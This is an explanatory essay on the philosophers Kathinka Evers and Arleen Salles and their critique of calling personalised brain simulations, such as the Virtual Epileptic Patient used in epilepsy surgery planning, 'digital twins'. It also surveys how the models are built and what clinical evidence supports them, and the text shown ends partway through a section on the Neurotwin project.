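# Kathinka Evers and Arleen Salles on digital brain twins and brain simulation

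## The Uppsala philosophers and the virtual brains they studied

Kathinka Evers and Arleen Salles are philosophers who study the ethics of brain research. Much of their joint work is about computer models of the human brain. Their main question is what a hospital has when it models a patient's brain. Developers have called such a model a "virtual brain" and a "digital twin", names that suggest rather different answers. Evers and Salles worked on the question within the Human Brain Project, the European research programme whose scientists were building the models.

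Evers is a professor of philosophy at the Centre for Research Ethics and Bioethics (CRB) at Uppsala University in Sweden. In the Human Brain Project she led the subproject on ethics and society, and later its work on neuroethics and philosophy. Salles was a senior researcher at CRB and leads NeuroeticaBA, a neuroethics group in Buenos Aires. She was deputy leader of the Human Brain Project's work package on responsible research and innovation, the European Union's term for bringing ethical and social questions into research while it is under way.

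The Human Brain Project ran from October 2013 to 30 September 2023. *A closer look at scientific advances*, a booklet from the project's last year, reports more than 500 researchers at over 150 institutions in 19 countries, and funding of 607 million euros including contributions from partners. About 5% of the budget went to social science and the humanities, according to the project's closing catalogue of ethics publications (Human Brain Project, 2023). In the final phase, from 2020, the project broke up its separate ethics subproject and placed philosophers and ethicists within the scientific work packages. Salles described them as "not the ethics police but colleagues".

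*Epistemic Challenges of Digital Twins & Virtual Brains* (Evers and Salles, 2021), the central text of their collaboration, reflects that closeness. The project funded the article, and Evers and Salles acknowledge that its technical account of the models comes from Viktor Jirsa and Maxime Guye, two of the scientists who develop them. Readers therefore get a description that the builders would recognise, but not an independent audit of it. The two philosophers still objected to the project's own vocabulary.

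The project left behind EBRAINS, an online research infrastructure run by a non-profit association in Brussels. Researchers use it to share data, consult a detailed atlas of the human brain, run simulations and get time on supercomputers. Most current work on virtual brains in Europe uses it.

Since 2007, Evers has published work developing an approach she calls fundamental neuroethics. Applied ethics usually starts with a finished technology and asks whether, and on what terms, people may use it. Fundamental neuroethics starts earlier, by examining what scientists mean by terms such as "brain model" and "consciousness", how they arrive at their knowledge, and what a given result allows them to conclude. Evers and Salles hold that unclear concepts have consequences outside philosophy, because patients and the public form hopes and fears around the words that scientists choose. In an interview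 for the Human Brain Project booklet, Salles said that one obstacle to neuroethics is the belief that ethics amounts to obeying the law and a few basic principles. She called such compliance "the bare minimum". A research team could satisfy every rule on consent and data protection and still leave patients with a false idea of what the model of their brain contains.

The term "digital twin" came from engineering, where it means a computer model of one particular physical object, updated with data from that object and used to monitor it and predict its behaviour. In aviation, for instance, a digital twin simulates changes in the material of one aircraft so that engineers can estimate the state of its structure and the probability that it will fail. Unlike an aircraft, a brain was not designed by people who know its parts. How much of a brain a computer model can contain depends on how the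 model is made.

### How a virtual brain is built

The Virtual Brain (TVB) is the simulation software that the Human Brain Project used. Sanz Leon, Knock and colleagues (2013) presented it in *The Virtual Brain* as a platform for simulating the network of the full brain and generating the kinds of signal that scanners and electrodes pick up. TVB simulates the average activity in each brain region rather than each of the human brain's about 86 billion nerve cells.

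Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, describe the procedure in detail for 30 patients at La Timone hospital in Marseille whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. The models are a type called the Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP), which estimates where a patient's seizures start. Doctors are now testing the VEP in a clinical trial.

The first step is to map the brain's anatomy. An ordinary MRI scan shows the shape of the patient's brain, and software uses a standard atlas to divide it into 162 regions, each containing roughly half a billion nerve cells on average. A second scan, diffusion MRI, tracks the movement of water in the tissue, from which software infers the paths of the nerve fibres. The Marseille team sampled 15 million such paths per brain and counted how many joined each pair of regions. The counts fill a 162-by-162 table called the patient's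 connectome, a map of the connections between brain regions. Each entry is a weight between 0 and 1 that represents the strength of a connection.

The connectome is an estimate. D'Angelo, Gandini Wheeler-Kingshott and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual brain models*, point out that the method both misses real fibres and finds false ones. It also does not show whether signals excite or inhibit the receiving region, or which way they travel. The table is therefore symmetric, so the weight from region A to region B always equals the weight from B to A, which is not true of real brains.

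In the second step each region gets a set of equations for its average activity, which modellers call a neural mass model. The connectome links the regions into one network. In the form that Dollomaja and colleagues give, the whole model is

$$\dot{\psi}_i(t) = F(\psi_i(t)) + K \sum_{j=1}^{L} W_{ij}\, S(\psi_i(t), \psi_j(t))$$

Here $\psi_i(t)$ is the state of region $i$ at time $t$, a short list of numbers that describes the average activity of its nerve cells. The dot means rate of change, so the left-hand side is how fast that state is changing. $F$ is how the region would change on its own, and the rest of the equation is the influence of the other regions. $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between regions $i$ and $j$, taken from the connectome. $S$ is a function that turns the states of the two regions into an effect on region $i$, and the sum adds up these effects over all $L$ regions.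 $K$ is a single number that scales every connection. If $K$ were zero, the regions would not affect one another.

In the epilepsy models, $S$ is the difference in activity between two regions. For the same difference, a link of weight 0.5 passes on half as much as a link of weight 1. Fuller versions of the equation, such as the one in *Cohort-amortized personalization* (2026), add random noise and a delay for each link, so a region responds to what a distant region was doing a moment earlier.

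The choice of $F$ depends on the disease. For epilepsy, the Marseille group uses a model called the Epileptor, which has six linked equations per region, or 972 for the whole brain. The computer solves them in steps of half a millisecond. The most important parameter clinically is the region's excitability. If it is above a critical value, the region produces seizures by itself; otherwise, the region has a seizure only when one spreads from its neighbours.

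The third step is to infer each region's excitability from the patient's own recordings, because no scan shows it. For the epilepsy patients, these recordings came from electrodes that surgeons had placed inside the brain. The modellers look for parameter values that make the model produce signals like the recorded ones. They can search for the single set of values that fits best, which D'Angelo and colleagues describe as still the most common method. They can also use Bayesian inference, as the VEP does, which combines prior knowledge with the recordings and returns a range of plausible values with their probabilities. The range is useful because many different configurations of a brain can produce the same large-scale activity, so a close fit does not prove that the fitted values are the true ones.

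Once the model's parameters are set, the computer calculates the activity of all the regions and then what each electrode would register, counting nearby regions more heavily than distant ones. A doctor can compare these simulated traces with the real traces from the same electrodes. Researchers can also change something in the model, for example by stimulating one region, and run it again. EBRAINS's *Personalised Virtual Brain Twins* describes the main attraction as being able to try out an intervention before anyone applies it to the patient's brain.

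Evers and Salles reduce the procedure to two steps of personalisation, first inferring the connectome and then fitting the parameters to the person's brain signals. They place the resulting model between the traditional neural network, an algorithm that contains no data from any brain, and the living brain.

### One person's data and other people's

Even a carefully personalised model is only partly specific to the patient. In the Marseille procedure, the shape of the brain, the weights in the connectome, the positions of the electrodes and the excitability of each region come from the individual. The model also uses an atlas to define the regions, six equations that are the same in every region of every patient, and constants in those equations, most of which don't come from the individual; nor does the atlas. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, a position paper that Salles co-wrote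 with many of the project's scientists, correctly describes modellers as starting with a generic brain model and then constraining it with one person's imaging data.

A second kind of borrowing, which Evers and Salles discuss the most, supplies fine detail. They start with the ideal of a digital copy with complete biological realism, which would have to specify the position and momentum of every molecule in the brain. Nobody can measure that, so modellers have two options. They can describe the brain more coarsely, at the scale of cells or clusters of cells, where non-invasive imaging and mathematics are feasible. Or they can fill in the missing detail from other sources, such as brains donated after death. The second option improves the resolution but makes the model less true to the patient, because the added detail comes from a different brain that is no longer alive.

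TVB researchers in the Human Brain Project chose a hybrid approach, constraining a high-resolution model with the individual patient's scans and recordings. A virtual brain built only from the patient's own data would have little spatial detail, and a detailed model without any personal data would be useless for treating that patient.

Two of the project's own resources illustrate the borrowed part. BigBrain is a three-dimensional reconstruction of one donor's brain at close to single-cell resolution, which teams in Montreal and Jülich released in 2013. For the Julich Brain Atlas, researchers stained and scanned thousands of thin sections from 23 post-mortem brains. They overlaid maps of ten brains for each area, so the atlas records how much the area's size and position vary from person to person. The Human Brain Project planned to make its epilepsy models more accurate by adding BigBrain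 data, which means a surgeon looking at such a model would see structure that was never measured in the patient.

Jirsa's group does not regard this as a failure. In *Virtual brain twins*, Wang, Triebkorn and colleagues (2024) define a virtual brain twin as a personalised model that represents an individual's brain "at the system level of description". They say the model should be as simple as it can be while still answering a particular research or clinical question, and that the aim is not to resemble the biological brain in as much detail as possible. On that view, borrowed detail is harmless if it helps with the question, and the reasonable test is whether the predictions hold for the patient. This seems right, but a doctor can apply the test only to predictions that someone has checked. For everything else, it matters a good deal which parts of the model came from the patient.

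Sorting that out is likely to get harder, because future models may well hold both more personal data and more borrowed data. To give the connectome directions, D'Angelo and colleagues describe transferring the known routes of nerve fibres from macaque monkeys to humans, a step they say needs careful validation. They also suggest using gene-expression data from a public atlas as a general constraint on models of any healthy brain. Other additions they list would come from the patient, including scans of neurotransmitter receptors and estimates of how fast signals travel along the fibres.

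### The work in 2025 and 2026

The largest current effort is the Virtual Brain Twin project, which EBRAINS coordinates and Jirsa directs scientifically. It has 10 million euros from the European Commission and runs from January 2024 to December 2027. It studies psychosis in people with schizophrenia. According to EBRAINS's *Virtual Brain Twin*, between 30 and 50% of patients with schizophrenia respond inadequately to existing antipsychotic drugs, and the project's researchers hope a personalised brain model will help doctors choose the drug and dose.

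That is still some way off. The project's first official report, CORDIS's *Virtual Brain Twin for personalised treatment of Psychiatric Disorders*, covers the period to June 2025. By then the partners had built a whole-brain model of schizophrenia that includes the dopamine system, which they describe as the first of its kind, and had released software for processing brain scans. Clinical trials were among the next steps. In November 2025 one of the software partners reported on a first hackathon to prepare the trial (Burgstahler, 2025, *Virtual Brain Twin*). The case for using these models in psychiatry therefore rests so far on modelling rather than results in patients.

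The project continues the practice of working with ethicists from the start. Its social scientists interview patients, relatives and clinicians and hold joint design sessions with them, and CORDIS reports that these interviews and sessions influence the rules on consent and data. Uppsala University is not a listed partner. The Uppsala group went on to a different digital twin project, Neurotwin, which the university's *Brain, consciousness & artificial intelligence* lists among its research.

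In May 2026 more than 160 researchers met in Munich to debate what EBRAINS should do over the next ten years. Personalised brain twins for clinical use emerged as a leading priority. Jirsa told EBRAINS in an interview afterwards that the same requests had appeared in very different proposals, including requests for shared benchmarks and validation frameworks, above all for models meant to become clinical-grade digital twins. He said the bottleneck is moving from the individual model to "the shared scaffolding that lets models be compared, trusted, and reused". This is a significant concession from the scientist who leads the development of TVB. A hospital can already compare a patient's simulated signals with the recorded ones, but the field has yet to agree on how closely they must match before a doctor relies on the model.

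## What a brain simulation can claim to represent

How closely a model's signals must match a patient's depends on what doctors want the match to prove. Evers took up that question with Yadin Dudai, a neuroscientist at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel who also worked in the Human Brain Project. In *To Simulate or Not to Simulate*, Dudai and Evers (2014) call "simulation" an umbrella term because its meaning and goals differ between disciplines.

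Farisco, Kotaleski and Evers (2018), in *Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness*, distinguish a narrow sense of "simulation" from a broad one. In the narrow sense, simulation means using a computer to solve an equation that can't be solved exactly on paper. In the broad sense, it is the whole process of developing, using and justifying a model based on such equations. The Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) counts as a simulation in the narrow sense once the computer solves its equations, but the broad sense also requires its builders to argue that the equations describe the patient's brain.

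In *Simulation in computational neuroscience*, the philosopher Irvine adopts a definition of a simulation as a sequence of states over time that represents another such sequence. In the VEP, the computed activity of 162 regions represents a seizure moving through one person's brain.

Farisco and colleagues cite a scale with five grades of biological fidelity for such representations. A model of the highest grade could be connected to a living brain or body and do the job of the part it replaces. The next grade reproduces how one subsystem functions, and the third reproduces only its dynamics. A model of the fourth grade, roughly where the VEP belongs, covers a subsystem or the whole brain but leaves out details to capture some overall properties. The lowest grade only demonstrates that a computer can run a very large network, and its builders don't claim that the network matches brain data,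 so a very large simulation may represent very little of the brain.

### Understanding and the experienced brain

According to Uppsala University's *Brain simulation raises questions*, a summary of the 2014 article, many scientists think that understanding a system means having a mental model that lets them predict how it would behave under different conditions. Brain scientists had such models for only a limited number of basic functions.

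Modellers often also assume that understanding a system requires being able to rebuild it in detail from its components. Dudai and Evers connect this assumption to an old maxim, revived by the philosopher Giambattista Vico in 1710, that only the maker of a thing can fully understand it. The maxim makes building a thing necessary for understanding it, but not sufficient. A team could assemble a simulation from millions of measurements, watch it reproduce a brain rhythm and still not know which measurements mattered. According to the Uppsala centre's Ethics Blog, the question of whether building a simulation brings understanding applies to small brain functions as much as to the distant goal of simulating a whole brain.

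Dudai and Evers also argue that a realistic simulation must cover more than the brain. The brain constantly exchanges signals with the rest of the body, and its state depends substantially on that exchange, and also on the person's past experience. A realistic model would therefore have to represent an experienced brain in a body. Evers said that neglecting experience would severely limit the outcome of any simulation, while including it would mean simulating real-life situations and their social context, which she called "a daunting task".

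A modeller could object to the argument's step from what shapes a brain to what a model of the brain must contain. A model need not simulate a cause if someone can measure its effect. Whatever experience has done to the large fibre bundles should show up, at least roughly, in the patient's connectome, so a personalised brain model can include some results of experience without simulating the experience itself. This works best for short predictions. Most seizures end within minutes, whereas patients may take an antipsychotic drug for months or years. Over that time the brain keeps changing in response to the body and daily life, and the basic network equation has no term for either.

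The argument therefore still largely holds for psychiatry. *Simulation of mental disorders* (2016), a later article from the Weizmann Institute on which Evers commented in draft, similarly argues that high-fidelity models of mental illness are not yet possible, because too little is known about how the biology relates to what patients experience. Simulating a few selected features of specific symptoms may still be useful.

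Farisco and colleagues also question whose brain a simulation represents. The parts of a brain change one another as they interact, in ways that look random. Modellers can extract general rules from these interactions and simulate one possible course of events, but the result is a typical brain, not a particular person's. Farisco and colleagues still consider a typical brain useful, because researchers could infer properties of real brains from it and might eventually train it into an individual one. The VEP combines generic equations with one patient's data, so it falls between a typical brain and an individual one.

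### Complexity and transparency

In their 2021 article, Evers and Salles generalise the problem to any object someone might want to model. They compare objects on two scales: complexity, which is how intricate an object's structure and function are, and transparency, which is how well people know and understand it. They place objects relative to one another, without assigning numbers.

| Object | Complexity | Transparency |
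|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Very high | Low, since no well-integrated theory explains how it works |
| Heart | Lower, notably in function | Higher than the brain's |
| Aeroplane | High for a machine | High, since people designed it |
| Car | Lower than the aeroplane's | High, possibly equal to the aeroplane's |

The aeroplane shows that a complex object can still be well understood. But Evers and Salles argue that the brain's complexity itself limits how much anyone can find out about it, because each nerve cell has about 10,000 connections to others and no one can fully separate the brain's workings from those of the body. The scales of complexity and understanding are therefore less independent in practice than in theory.

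Evers and Salles write that the challenge of building an adequate twin increases with the object's complexity and also "in terms of its epistemic transparency". Read literally, this would make a well-understood object harder to model than an obscure one. They clearly mean that difficulty rises as transparency falls, since they treat the brain's opacity as a reason why modelling it is hard.

Evers and Salles also ask whether it is rational to try to build a virtual twin of something as complex and opaque as the brain. They answer that it is, provided scientists set modest goals and interpret the results modestly. One could add that some aspects of an object can be more transparent than others. Researchers may understand reasonably well how seizures spread between brain regions, yet have almost no idea how the same regions store a memory. A model of seizures needs only the first kind of knowledge,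 so the brain's position on the grid is a poor guide to whether that model will work.

The heart is a useful intermediate case. Cardiologists are developing models that combine statistics from large populations with known mechanisms of the heart and data from the individual patient. A fully developed version would use wearable sensors to follow a person through life. Evers and Salles reported in 2021 that these models had not reached wide clinical use, even though the heart is simpler and better understood than the brain. Researchers had trouble validating the models beyond the initial concept, and doctors could not see how the models arrived at their predictions.

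Evers and Salles ask how similar such a model must be to the patient's heart to be useful, but they don't set a threshold. There probably isn't a general one. A model that helps a doctor choose between two treatments has to be accurate about whatever makes one treatment work better than the other, and can be crude about the rest.

### The evidence from epilepsy surgery

Epilepsy is the clearest test of this, because the clinical question is narrow. In focal epilepsy, seizures start in a limited part of the brain, and when drugs fail, surgeons may cure the patient by removing that part. Only around 50% of patients become seizure-free after surgery, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving EPilepsy Surgery Management and progNOsis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software (VEP)*, and the rate has not improved much in 50 years.

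Proix, Bartolomei and colleagues first tried the VEP on a group of patients in 2017. In *Individual brain structure and modelling predict seizure propagation*, they built brain models of 15 people with drug-resistant epilepsy and compared the simulated spread of seizures with recordings from electrodes inside the brain and with the doctors' diagnosis. Evers and Salles cite the work as a sign of clinical promise, because surgery had worse outcomes for patients in whom the model had marked additional regions as diseased. With only 15 patients, however, a few poor outcomes could create or hide such a pattern.

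In 2023 Huifang Wang, Jirsa and colleagues published a larger test of the VEP on past data from 53 patients. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, a 2026 review, gives the VEP's precision as 0.6, meaning that about six in ten of the regions it identified as seizure sources were also on the clinicians' list.

The other four in ten may be errors by the model or regions the clinicians missed, and the results from the 25 patients who had surgery help a little in telling which. The researchers calculated a false discovery rate, defined as the share of the regions identified by the VEP that the surgeons had not removed. Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery* reports that this rate averaged 0.407 in patients who still had seizures after surgery, higher than in those who were seizure-free. The difference could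 arise because the surgeons left behind diseased tissue that the model had found, or because patients with widespread disease tend both to do badly in surgery and to get larger maps from the model.

Studies of past patients cannot fully resolve this, because nobody knows for certain where a real patient's seizures start. Dollomaja and colleagues built their 30 virtual patients for this reason. The researchers chose where each virtual patient's seizures start, so they can check whether a method finds the right place. A method that passes has recovered the settings of a model, but applying that result to real patients depends on the assumption that real seizures follow similar equations.

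EPINOV, a randomised trial sponsored by Marseille's public hospitals, tests whether the VEP is useful in practice. The planned enrolment is 356 patients, aged 12 to 65, at 11 French centres. Surgical teams have access to the VEP's results for only one of the two groups of patients. The outcomes include how often patients have seizures a year after surgery. Aix-Marseille Université also announced that researchers would later run the VEP on control patients who had surgery and compare its simulated operations with the real results. The trial is open-label (doctors and patients know who is in which group), so the VEP could affect outcomes simply by making a surgeon more confident.

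The trial has not yet produced results on whether the VEP group did better. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, an account of a session at its 2025 summit, gave late 2026 as the expected end of the evaluation phase, with data analysis to follow in Marseille. Even if the results are good, the software would not reach hospitals immediately, because the commercial version developed by the company VB-Tech needs further clinical investigation.

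At the same session, Wang presented a patient for whom the model indicated that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures. No one can test this in that patient because surgeons have already removed the tissue. The claim's credibility therefore depends on whether the model has the mechanism right.

### What a correct prediction shows about the mechanism

An invented example shows why a good fit is not enough. Suppose a region's activity is the sum of its local drive and the input from one neighbour, and the electrodes record an activity of 5. One model attributes 4 to local drive and 1 to the neighbour, while a second attributes 1 to local drive and 4 to the neighbour. Both fit the recording perfectly, but if a surgeon cuts the connection, the first predicts that the activity will fall to 4, and the second that it will fall to 1.

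The same example in symbols is

$$a = d + wx$$

where $a$ is the region's activity, $d$ its local drive, $x$ the neighbour's activity and $w$ the strength of the connection. If $x$ is 1, the recording tells us only that $d + w = 5$, and infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy that. A second recording with the neighbour's activity at 2 would separate the two models, because the first predicts 4 + 2 = 6 and the second 1 + 8 = 9.

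In the VEP, a region's excitability corresponds roughly to $d$, and the connectome weights, scaled by $K$, correspond to $w$. A surgeon would treat a region that starts seizures differently from one that seizures only spread to. The patient's scan and the Bayesian fitting rule out many combinations, but more than one explanation may remain.

The words "under different conditions" matter in the account of understanding that Dudai and Evers discuss, because two models can fit every recording made so far and still represent the operation differently.

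Researchers have modelled seizures in very different ways. In *Epidemic models characterize seizure propagation and the effects of epilepsy surgery*, Millán, van Straaten and colleagues (2022) treat a seizure like an infection spreading through the patient's brain network, with each region either susceptible or infected. Their model has nothing like the six equations that the VEP uses for each region. The two approaches may well be compatible, as descriptions of the same process at different levels. But if a model this simple can capture how seizures spread, a more elaborate model's success in doing so is weak evidence that its details are right.

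In *What is computational neuroscience?*, the neuroscientist Brette makes a more general objection. Physicists simulate a nuclear explosion because they want to know its large-scale behaviour and cannot easily run the experiment. In neuroscience, he argues, researchers can observe the large-scale behaviour by watching the animal. They use simulations to study the microstructure, which they did not know when they built the model, so they must assume that their initial measurements were enough to determine it. Virtual surgery is closer to the nuclear case than Brette's contrast implies, because doctors want to know about large-scale behaviour that they cannot safely test. But its predictions depend on hidden quantities such as excitability, so his objection still applies.

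### Whether scale and richer data narrow the gap

Modellers respond to this by adding constraints. Henry Markram, who launched the Human Brain Project, told an interviewer in Technology Networks' *The Markram Interviews Part One* that real biology is a minuscule subset of what is theoretically possible, and that modellers can find that subset by letting everything in the brain constrain everything else. Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argue more modestly that researchers have more ways to reject a model if it predicts several kinds of signal at once, such as the firing of single cells and the electrical field around them. In the invented example, a second measurement likewise eliminates one of the two models.

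What a simulation can claim to represent also depends on its scale. In 2014, Dudai and Evers counted insufficient computing power among the obstacles to simulating a brain. *Human brain computing and brain-inspired intelligence* (Feng, Jirsa and Lu, 2024) describes a network of up to 20 billion simulated nerve cells, just under a quarter of the number in a human brain. The paper reports that the closer the model came to the brain in size and architecture, the more its activity resembled that of a real brain, both at rest and during tasks. This is evidence that scale matters for resemblance, but weaker evidence that the model works the way a brain does, because success is again measured by how well signals match, and a larger model usually has more ways to produce a match.

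Work based on a much smaller model gives a better idea of how richer data can constrain a simulation. Between 2006 and 2011, Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann built a model of the circuit under one square millimetre of sensory cortex, with about 77,000 nerve cells and 300 million connections. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers had reused it in 52 published studies by March 2024. One group combined adapted copies into a model of all the vision-related areas in one half of a macaque's brain. In the first version, some groups of cells were almost silent and others fired far too much, so comparison with real firing rates showed that the model was wrong. A revised version, which sorted the cells into clusters, produced plausible rates in every area.

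They do not always do so. Another group, in Brazil, replaced the model's identical nerve cells with other types. Giving each population its own type of cell changed the network's spontaneous activity significantly. Making the cells behave randomly made no notable difference, so one could not tell from the network's activity whether its cells were random or deterministic.

Potjans and Diesmann wanted to explain how the wiring of the cortex shapes its activity. They kept the nerve cells identical to minimize the influence of the cells' own peculiarities. This makes the model less realistic but the explanation clearer. The VEP, by contrast, is meant to predict what will happen to a patient. A surgeon could reasonably rely on it even if its equations describe brain tissue poorly, provided its predictions have proved accurate for similar operations. EPINOV's planned comparison of simulated and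 real operations in the control group would test this by checking the model against what surgeons did and what happened next.

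## Whether a brain model should be called a twin, and what is at stake for patients

Even if a virtual brain predicts the results of operations reliably, that does not make it a twin of the patient's brain. In their 2021 article, Evers and Salles argue that scientists should not call the Human Brain Project's virtual brains "digital twins", even as a metaphor. They start from what engineers expect of a digital twin and derive three conditions for the link between an object and its model:

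- a seamless connection, which they take to mean that one cannot easily tell the object from the copy
- an exchange of data in real time
- a unique identifier, so that each model belongs to exactly one object and each object to exactly one model

They think virtual brains probably satisfy these conditions. Their objection is to what the word suggests, and it has four steps:

1. Virtual brains may meet the conditions for a digital twin, but they reproduce only selected functions of a brain.
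2. People outside the field will probably take "twin" to mean a replica of the brain.
3. Misunderstandings of this kind create unrealistic hopes and unfounded fears, and they can cost science the public's trust.
4. Scientists should therefore avoid the term.

### Whether virtual brains meet the conditions

Evers and Salles cite the Virtual Epileptic Patient (VEP) as an example of a seamless connection. Several features of its simulated signals are indistinguishable from those of the patient's real ones. In the engineering survey they draw on, sensors create the connection by sending live data to the model. Resemblance is not such a connection, since a model can resemble a ten-year-old recording without receiving any live data.

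A hospital can supply the unique identifier by putting the patient's number on the file. An exact one-to-one match is harder to defend, since two teams using different atlases could produce two models of the same brain.

The VEP does not exchange data in real time. Its modellers fit it to past scans and recordings, so it doesn't reflect later changes in the brain until someone fits it again. Evers and Salles describe a virtual brain as "minimally a synchronized connection" between a computer and a physical object, but they don't describe any live feed of data. By their own conditions the VEP is not a digital twin, so the case against the word "twin" is stronger than they make it.

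That technical objection would no longer apply if modellers added live data. *The coming decade of digital brain research*, the Human Brain Project's position paper, describes a possible case involving patients whose seizures persist even under anaesthesia. Doctors could try out many models of such a patient while an EEG, which records brain signals from the scalp, keeps supplying new data. The objection about public understanding would remain, and might get stronger, because a model that changes with the patient looks even more like a copy.

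### Whether the word misleads anyone

Evers and Salles write that non-experts are "quite likely" to think of a digital twin as a replica. They cite no study that asked patients what the term means. They do cite research in which lay people found neuroscientific terminology particularly compelling, which is a reason for caution with any term from brain science.

What institutions tell the public provides some indirect evidence. In *A digital brain twin for neuroscience research*, CORDIS, the European Commission's information service on the research it funds, describes digital twins as "almost exact replicas" of industrial products and adds that a project called Neurotwin borrows the concept for brain models. Alzheimer Europe, a federation of patient associations, calls digital twins "our real-time, virtual representations" in *eBRAIN-Health*.

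These descriptions are evidence of what people hear, which may differ from what they come to believe. A fairly cheap experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would give patients information sheets that were identical except that half called the model a "digital twin" and half a "personalised brain model", then ask all the patients what they think the model contains and how far they would trust it.

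Defenders of "twin" can reply that it is a settled technical term. In *Scientists propose cognitive "digital twins" to monitor and protect mental health*, Dunabeitia (2025) grants that "twins" makes people think of two identical people, but points out that the word has a different meaning in technology. Other fields reuse ordinary words without much trouble, as computing does with "virus".

The technical meaning is less settled than this defence requires. In *Data-driven techniques for translational neuroscience and personalized neuro-health* (2026), a digital twin of the brain is a personalised model calibrated to someone's imaging data that need not be updated. Another recent review, *From fragmented neurotechnologies to closed-loop brain health systems*, makes continuous updating part of the definition. In that review, a brain twin should also cover the rest of the body, including conditions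 such as diabetes and kidney disease. The French Digital Health Delegation's *Digital Twins in Health* (2025) likewise defines a twin as continuously evolving. The VEP meets the first of these definitions but not the other two.

The idea that a digital twin is a replica came from engineers as well as lay people. Evers and Salles quote an early engineering definition by Grieves and Vickers, which says that a digital twin "fully describes" a product, down to the atomic level. Patients who take "twin" to mean a replica are close to what these engineers originally meant.

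The claim about lost trust is plausible but has the least support, since Evers and Salles give no case of patients who turned against brain research after learning what a "twin" really was. The word may also influence people other than patients. In *Language matters*, a commentary on the "digital twin" metaphor in medicine, the sociologist Deborah Lupton argues that the choice of language is persuasive and affects decisions about research and healthcare funding. If so, researchers have a financial reason to keep an impressive name.

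*De-mystifying medical digital twins*, a post from the University of Helsinki, argues instead that people should stop getting caught up in definitions and ask whether these tools suit healthcare systems at all. That is a fair warning, but hospital staff can't judge whether a tool suits their hospital without knowing what it contains, and the name is often the first thing they learn about it. Changing a word is also easy, at least before projects and companies have adopted it, so Evers and Salles do not need very strong evidence for their advice.

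### The search for another name

The term "digital cousin" came from mining. A digital mine needs models of the machinery and of the surrounding rock and groundwater. People designed the machinery but only partly know the geology. Hodgkinson and Elmouttie argued in 2020 that a digital copy of a geological system may not be accurate enough to count as a twin. Such a copy could still be useful, and "cousin" meant that it was related to the real rock but was not its exact counterpart.

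Evers and Salles consider calling brain models "cousins" or "siblings". Using these terms would mean deciding how much similarity makes a model a twin rather than a sibling or a cousin, and Evers and Salles doubt that this would be useful. They lean towards a term that doesn't suggest family likeness.

"Virtual brain" avoids the kinship implied by "twin", but it suggests that the computer contains a whole brain, although the model covers only particular connections or functions. "Brain model" is more modest, and "targeted brain model" makes clear that only part of the brain is modelled. In discussion with Evers and Salles, Jirsa pointed out that such terms could apply to almost anything. He wanted the name to convey that the model uses one person's brain scans and can generate signals like that person's. The word "virtual" does convey an ability to generate something, as in "virtual reality".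 The article ends without choosing a name.

On the Uppsala centre's Ethics Blog, editor Pär Segerdahl reports in *Digital twins, virtual brains and the dangers of language* that Evers and Salles think it would probably be wiser to speak of digital siblings or cousins. This overstates their position, since they raise the idea as a question and then look for an alternative.

Segerdahl himself argues that "copy" and "replica" guide people's thinking just as well and just as badly as "twin" does. He compares a digital twin to the magical map in the Harry Potter books that shows where everyone in the school is walking. The map copies only people's footsteps, which is enough for its purpose. If he is right, no single noun will solve the problem, and scientists would do better to name the model's function. A phrase like "a model of how this patient's seizures spread" is longer, but a patient can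 see from it what the model is for.

### Why limited fidelity may be a virtue

Evers and Salles also ask whether a twin of a brain would be desirable. They suggest, crediting Katharina Dornenzweig, that a virtual brain's lack of similarity to a real one might be a virtue. The model can reproduce the functions that matter for treating a disease without raising the questions a full replica would: whether it could be conscious, what moral status it has compared with a human brain, and whether it blurs the accepted boundary between persons and objects.

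This is an argument for low fidelity only if patients lose nothing by it. If a more detailed model made operations safer, doctors would have a strong reason to want the detail. Like Jirsa's group, the Neurotwin team does not think it needs a full copy. It wrote in a CORDIS progress report, *Digital twins for model-driven non-invasive electrical brain stimulation*, that "digital carbon copies of detailed microcircuitry are most likely not required" for planning brain stimulation.

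Low fidelity also doesn't protect patients' privacy. A crude model that accurately predicts dementia is as sensitive as a detailed one, because an insurer or employer would care about the prediction.

### Four categories, and the return of the replica

Evers, Salles, Jirsa and others wrote the 2024 position paper. Citing the 2021 article, they warned that the term "digital twin" can create unrealistic expectations, but they kept the term and tried to settle its meaning. They distinguished four categories.

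| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Brain model | Any digital representation of a brain, from an atlas to an artificial neural network |
| Personalised brain model | A general model that includes one person's data, such as the VEP |
| Digital twin | A next-generation personalised model, built for a specific question, that keeps changing as new real-world data come in |
| Full replica | A complete representation of every aspect of a brain at every level, which is hypothetical |

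This is a sensible compromise because it treats updating as the defining feature of a digital twin, so one can check whether a given model qualifies. The authors say a full replica is not achievable and has no clear practical use. They also expect a high-fidelity twin with almost live updates to be a long way off.

However, they did not keep to their own scheme. Later in the same paper they call the model in the EPINOV trial "a twin", although the VEP is their example of a personalised brain model. Evers and Salles had also been inconsistent. The references in Salles's slides for a 2022 talk include a 2021 text they wrote with Guye and Jirsa on building "in silico twins of our brains".

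In 2025 EBRAINS, the Human Brain Project's successor organisation, described a virtual brain twin as a "personalised digital replica of an individual's brain network". The word "network" limits the claim, but the procedure EBRAINS goes on to describe produces a personalised brain model. Within about a year, EBRAINS was thus ignoring the position paper's distinction by describing such a model with the word the paper had reserved for something impossible.

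### Neurotwin and its trial

The Neurotwin project applied the idea of a brain twin to people with Alzheimer's disease. It ran from January 2021 to December 2024 with a budget of about 51 million Swedish kronor, according to Uppsala University's *Neurotwin*, and Evers and her colleague Manuel Guerrero took part. Giulio Ruffini, co-founder of the Barcelona company Neuroelectrics, coordinated the project.

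The planned models represent both how electric current flows through a person's head and how that person's brain network behaves. In CORDIS's *Digital twins of the brain to improve treatment outcomes*, Ruffini explains that his team uses a patient's scans to build and test such a model. They then try different electrode positions, current strengths, frequencies and timings on the computer, and update the model as new data arrive.

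The treatment passes a weak alternating current through electrodes on the scalp. In Alzheimer's disease, brain rhythms of around 40 cycles per second, called gamma activity, are weaker than normal. In mice, stimulation at that frequency reduced the proteins that build up in the disease.

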